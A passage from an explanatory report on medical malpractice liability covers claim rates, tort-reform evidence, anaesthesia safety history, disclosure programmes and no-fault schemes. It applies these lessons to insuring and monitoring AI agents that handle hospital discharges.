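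### How few injuries lead to claims

In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 and judged which had been injured by negligent care. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the patients to the state's malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that 1.53% of patients injured by negligence had filed one.

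New York as a whole had one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. This ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims in the sample were about events the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries.

With only eight claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 3.2%. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, also objects in *An "Epidemic" of Medical Malpractice?* that the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as negligence. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact figure, but a later study of 14,700 records, *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000), found much the same thing, with 97% of negligently injured patients not suing. Of the 18 patients in the sample who made a claim, 14 had no discernible negligence in their records. Patients who suffered negligence but did not sue were more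 likely to be old or poor.

Malpractice claims are not random, even though they match negligent injuries poorly. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (Mello and Hemenway, 2004) compares the mismatch to false positives in screening for a rare disease. Most hospital patients do not suffer a negligent injury, so even a tiny rate of claims among them can produce more claims than the negligently injured make. In New York, 0.13% of all patients made a claim, compared with 1.53% of those with negligent injuries, so a negligently injured patient was about 12 times as likely to claim as the average patient. Careless hospitals attract more claims but pay for very few of their mistakes.

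Once a patient files a claim, the malpractice system is reasonably accurate. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors review 1,452 closed claims. Insurers had paid 73% of the claims for injuries caused by medical error and refused 72% of those for injuries without error. The reviewers could see how each case had ended, which may have influenced their judgment. The process was also slow and expensive. Claims closed an average of five years after the injury, and every dollar of compensation came with 54 cents of overhead.

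These figures are much worse than the ones in the earlier discharge example, where patients traced one injury in four and the developer's expected liability was still less than the cost of the dose check. If only 2% of overdoses led to a successful claim, a fully liable developer would expect to pay 20 cents a run instead of $10, and a $4 check would cost it more than it saved. The share of successful claims would probably be higher for an injury as serious as this one, because the Utah and Colorado patients who did not sue were more likely to have minor disabilities.

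### Safety when the law changed

The largest review of whether liability improves care is by Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*. They found 37 studies that compared some measure of liability risk, such as insurance premiums or state laws, with how patients fared. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate, so the review counts results:

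| What the studies measured | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents | 12 | 7 | 5 |

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, calls the review's answer convincing but identifies a serious problem in the underlying studies. In 21 of the 37, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Bad care produces claims, so a hospital may have more liability because its care is worse, which could hide a real deterrent effect. Studies of changes in the law avoid most of this problem but have another, because doctors often don't know their state's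 law.

The American military allows a cleaner test because active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice when treated at military hospitals, but they can when treated at civilian ones, and their families can sue in either case. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measured how much more care active-duty patients received at civilian hospitals than at military ones, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places. It also examined what happened when military hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue.

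Both methods gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, with no measurable harm to their health. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), adds that these patients had 22% less diagnostic testing. It also cautions that service members are healthier than most people and that military doctors are more likely to be salaried.

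This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to order tests of little value, but weaker evidence about how lawsuits affect the safety of a hospital as a whole. A doctor can order fewer scans for a soldier than for the soldier's spouse, but both patients benefit from the same equipment, staffing and drug checks. If families' right to sue made the hospital improve those, soldiers would be safer too, and comparing the two groups on base would not reveal the improvement.

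*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), by contrast, found that preventable injuries in hospital became more common in states that capped non-economic damages, which compensate patients for pain and similar harm. The study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, including Texas and Florida, with 26 states that did not. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reported that an earlier version of the paper found an increase of 10% to 15%. The rise was gradual, and deaths did not go up.

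Zabinski and Black counted injuries using hospital billing records, which miss many of them. Something else could also have changed in those five states, as they acknowledged. But the pattern is plausible, because a hospital that cuts its spending on safety would not become dangerous immediately, and most extra mistakes would not kill anyone.

The newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), covers more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps generally did not harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the work. The review's tally for care outside obstetrics is less reassuring than its conclusion. Among the studies with stronger designs, two found fewer accidental deaths after caps and several found no change, but one found more deaths from medical complications, and Zabinski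 and Black found more non-fatal incidents. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study that found no effect may simply have been too imprecise to detect one, and that few studies correct for a recently discovered bias in comparing states that changed their laws at different times.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from what researchers counted. Death is easy to measure but rare, and most careless mistakes do not cause it. A study that looks only at deaths, or only at the first year or two after a law changes, could easily miss what Zabinski and Black found.

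The other part comes from the kind of legal change. Doctors have insurance, and Engstrom notes that a claim doesn't usually raise an individual doctor's premium. A cap on damages mostly changes what the insurer pays, but a change in what the law requires of doctors can alter what they do even if they never pay anything themselves. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found evidence that care improved in states that began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement was in places where care had been worse. Care did not deteriorate where the standard became more lenient.

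Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings that birth outcomes improved after states limited joint and several liability, which lets a patient collect the whole loss from any one defendant. They count three findings of no effect and none of harm. Doctors may have taken more care because they could no longer leave a richer co-defendant, such as the hospital, to pay their share. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, and patients may have collected less under the same laws.

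### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s, according to Medical Economics, about two in every 10,000 patients given an anaesthetic died, often because doctors had no reliable way to measure breathing or pulse. Specialists now estimate the risk for healthy patients at about one in 400,000. A tenfold improvement is a more cautious estimate than the 80-fold difference between these figures, because the older figure includes people who were already very ill.

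A common disaster was putting the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. The patient then gets no oxygen, and the anaesthetist may not notice until the heart begins to fail. Two devices made the mistake much easier to catch. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, and shows almost none if the tube is in the wrong place. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen is in the blood.

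CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, was paying heavily for anaesthesia accidents and pressed for a way to reduce them. A small group of anaesthetists wrote standards for the basic monitoring of every patient, which the hospitals adopted in 1985. For example, someone qualified had to stay with the patient throughout and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. Holzer (1989), writing for the Harvard insurance programme in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, says the standards drew on 13 years of the programme's losses. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) issued similar national standards in 1986.

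The society had also begun its Closed Claims Project, in which volunteer anaesthetists visit insurers, read the files of finished claims and summarise each one on a standard form. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) describes how the mix of claims changed over time, based on the 5,480 collected by then. Death or permanent, disabling injury was involved in 64% of claims from the 1970s and 41% of those from the 1990s. Breathing problems caused 36% of the claims from the 1970s and 14% of those from the 1990s. Claims for undetected placement of breathing tubes in the oesophagus almost disappeared.

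Percentages of claims don't measure accident rates, because the share involving deaths would also fall if more patients sued over minor injuries. Insurers' records are more persuasive. *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports that one Massachusetts insurer received 27 major claims for lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Doctors insured by CRICO gave some 280,000 anaesthetics from August 1985 without a catastrophic accident during an operation.

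CRICO then cut anaesthetists' premiums from five times those of its lowest-risk doctors to three times by 1989. Their premiums fell by 33% in that year alone, although Holzer notes that part of this was a reduction for every specialty. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes how, by 1990, some insurers were offering discounts to anaesthetists who followed the society's standards and used both devices.

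Nobody has measured how much of the improvement was due to liability. Pierce, who led the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, thought the standards and monitors deserved much of the credit but said the exact reasons might never be known. The accidents that disappeared were the kinds the new monitors detect, which is strong evidence that the technology helped. Posner found that heart problems and equipment failures caused about the same share of claims as before.

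Liability gave anaesthetists a motive to improve safety, and the claims files gave them a rare source of information. But liability cannot fully explain the improvement, because surgeons and obstetricians faced the same courts and rising premiums without improving as much. Outside Harvard, most of the discounts came after claims had fallen, so they rewarded the change more than they caused it. Anaesthetists also had an organised profession that was willing to study its own failures and write rules for all its members. Holzer, who worked in insurance and had reason to praise his own industry, gave most of the credit to the anaesthetists.

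### When the hospital admits the mistake

The claims files were useful, but by Posner's account they reached the database an average of five years after the injury. From July 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals tried to learn faster by investigating every claim themselves. If they found a medical error, they admitted it and offered compensation, and if not, they explained why and defended the case. They also began to look for injuries that no patient had complained about, and by 2003 they had connected the investigations to their safety work.

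Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared the periods before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

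Total liability costs fell by 59% as a share of the hospitals' revenue. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan in its later years, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop. Still, the programme shows that a hospital can admit mistakes without a surge in lawsuits, which many hospital lawyers feared.

It is less clear whether patients became safer, because the study counted claims and costs, not injuries. Compensation to patients fell by as much as total costs did. This could mean that the hospitals hurt fewer people, or that people who received an early apology and an offer accepted less than a court would have given them. Other hospitals have found the approach difficult to copy. Benjamin and Gallagher, two doctors who study these programmes, write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (2026) that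 25 years of effort have shown how hard it is to make honesty about mistakes routine.

Michigan had some unusual advantages. The hospitals owned their insurer, employed a closed group of doctors and generally settled in the institution's name. A hospital whose doctors each have their own insurer and lawyer cannot easily admit fault on everyone's behalf.

In the 1990s, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed giving every hospital a similar position by making it solely liable for malpractice by the doctors who practised there. Their proposal went further than corporate negligence, because the hospital would pay for a doctor's carelessness even if it had broken none of its own duties.

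The proposal has a practical advantage for insurers. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a survey in which 31% of American doctors had ever faced a malpractice suit. Most individual records therefore contain no claims, and an insurer can learn little from them about who is careless. A large hospital has enough claims for an insurer to notice a pattern and raise the premium, and enough authority over staffing and equipment to address the problem. Critics worried that doctors would lose their independence and feel less personally responsible.

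No American state has tried the full version, so there are no results to assess. Mello and colleagues still support it, and Sage and Underhill think it suits the United States now that most doctors work for hospitals or large groups. For the discharge orchestrator, it would simplify the patient's claim much as a common-enterprise rule would. But it would also release the developer, which knows most about the model, from liability unless the hospital could recover some of the cost from the developer by contract.

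### Compensation without fault

Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has compensated people injured in accidents, who in return cannot sue for compensation. Injured patients originally had to show a medical error or a rare and severe complication, so deciding who was to blame still took considerable effort. A 2005 reform removed that test. Patients now have to show only that treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment.

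Doctors can help a patient make a claim without admitting fault, which ought to make them more willing to report injuries. The agency that runs the scheme receives claims from across the country and must notify the authorities if it sees a risk to the public. A separate commissioner handles complaints about poor care. But the scheme does not charge a hospital more for injuring more patients, so any improvement depends on somebody studying the claims and acting on them.

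There is little evidence that this made New Zealand's hospitals safer than those in countries with lawsuits. A survey of 1998 admissions linked about 13% to an adverse event, meaning harm from medical care. *Investigating errors in medical imaging*, a Finnish study, gives a range of 4% to 17% for hospitals internationally. The comparison is inconclusive because the survey came before the 2005 reform and researchers in different countries count adverse events differently. Still, New Zealand's rate makes it hard to argue that patients suffer badly when they lose the right to sue.

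Finland has had compulsory patient insurance since 1987 and uses its claims in a similar way. Most of the injury claims analysed in the imaging study concerned delayed diagnoses, a pattern that a hospital can look for before it has a case of its own.

Car accidents are the best-studied test of whether people become careless without the threat of a lawsuit. Engstrom reports that some researchers found many more road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec after no-fault rules were adopted there, while more sophisticated studies of American states found no effect. But drivers can be hurt in their own crashes, which gives them a reason to be careful that a software vendor does not have.

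### What insurers will cover

Insurers could do for AI agents what CRICO did for anaesthesia, but many began by trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, the company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion that would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

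An AI exclusion could leave the vendor of the medicine-list subagent with no cover. General liability insurance normally pays for injuries to people, while the insurance that technology firms buy for faulty work often does not. If the vendor's general liability policy excludes AI and its faulty-work policy excludes bodily injury, neither would pay for the overdose, and a small vendor could not pay the $1,000,000 itself. The hospital is in a better position if its malpractice policy covers whatever goes wrong in treatment, but it would need to check that before connecting an orchestrator to patients' records.

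Specialist policies fill part of the gap. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the Canadian firm Armilla for losses caused by underperforming AI. Cover that pays out when performance falls below an agreed level suits a model that gets gradually worse, but it fits the discharge badly, because a subagent that copies one dose in 100,000 wrong has hardly underperformed.

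Some insurers will cover an agent only after someone has tested it. AIUC, an American start-up, sells insurance together with audits against a standard it helped to write. This resembles the discounts for anaesthetists who used a pulse oximeter, and it could solve the problem Shavell identified, that an insurer cannot reward a precaution it cannot observe. An auditor can easily verify that an orchestrator compares every dose with the chart, but an audit of the model's general behaviour is harder to interpret and goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. A firm that sells both the audit and the policy also has mixed incentives, because it loses money if a bad agent causes a claim but loses sales if too many agents fail the audit.

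### Too few claims to set a price

To set the right discount for the dose check, an insurer would have to know that the check cuts serious overdoses from one in 100,000 discharges to one in 500,000. Under a traditional actuarial rule, an insurer needs 1,082 claims before it relies entirely on its own experience to estimate how often claims occur. At one overdose in 100,000 discharges, even if every overdosed patient made a claim, reaching that number would take about 108 million discharges. That is roughly three years of admissions to every hospital in the United States, during which the developer would have replaced the model several times.

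Insurers often set prices with much less information, by extrapolating from similar risks and adding a margin for what they don't know. They could reasonably give a discount for the check today, because it is obvious how it prevents the injury. But they can't yet tell a developer whether $4 is too much to pay for the check, or which of two competing models deserves the lower premium.

Insurers also have to worry about many claims arriving at once. One anaesthetist's mistake does not make an anaesthetist in another city more likely to err. But if an update caused a popular model to misplace decimal points, it could injure patients at 1,000 hospitals in a week. At $1 million per hospital, the insurer would owe $1 billion, and its premiums from the unaffected hospitals might not come close to covering it. An insurer therefore has good reason to limit its cover for any one model, even if it is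 confident about the average risk.

### What a shared database would need

Anaesthetists acted before they could calculate accident rates. The 667 claims from the 1970s in Posner's database were far too few to set premiums for every kind of operation, but they were enough to show that patients were dying because nobody had noticed that they weren't breathing. A shared database of harm from AI agents could similarly show why harm happens well before it helped insurers set premiums.

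The Closed Claims Project accepts a case only if the file has enough detail to reconstruct the injury and the events that led to it. A useful file on the overdose would include the agents' provenance record and an account of the injury, including who noticed it and how long that took. It would also show what the hospital or vendor changed afterwards, and whether the change worked.

The database would also have to cover more than claims. If patients sue over 2% of negligent injuries, a database of lawsuits would omit almost all of these injuries, especially those to old and poor patients. Hospitals and vendors would also need to report injuries that led to no claim, and near misses, which are errors that a check caught in time. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so they would reveal a bad update within days, while lawsuits might take five years. But they are only a rough guide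 to serious harm, because the errors that checks catch may differ from the ones they miss.

Claims files didn't include the number of anaesthetics that had gone well, so Posner could give shares of claims but not rates of injury. Counting should be easier for agents, because software can log every run automatically. Each firm would report how many discharges its system had handled, including the uneventful ones, so that anyone using the database could compare two designs fairly.

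Firms will not volunteer any of this if a patient's lawyer can use the report against them. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* lists fear of lawsuits and of damage to reputation among the obstacles to judging how well hospitals handle injuries, and calls for better ways to share data between organisations. A reasonable compromise would follow the Frigo case, in which the law kept a committee's discussions secret but not the hospital's bylaws. A firm's report to the database could be confidential, while the original logs remained available to the injured patient so that the firm could not hide evidence by reporting it.

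Someone would also have to read the reports. The ASA paid for its project and anaesthetists did the reading, and both had an interest in accurate findings. Insurers hold the claims, developers can recognise a fault that many customers share, and hospitals know what happened to the patient, but each has a reason to blame the others. A regulator or an independent body could hold the data and require all of them to contribute. It would need people who understand both medicine and software, because a programmer reading the discharge might see a correctly formatted list and miss that 5 milligrams was dangerous.
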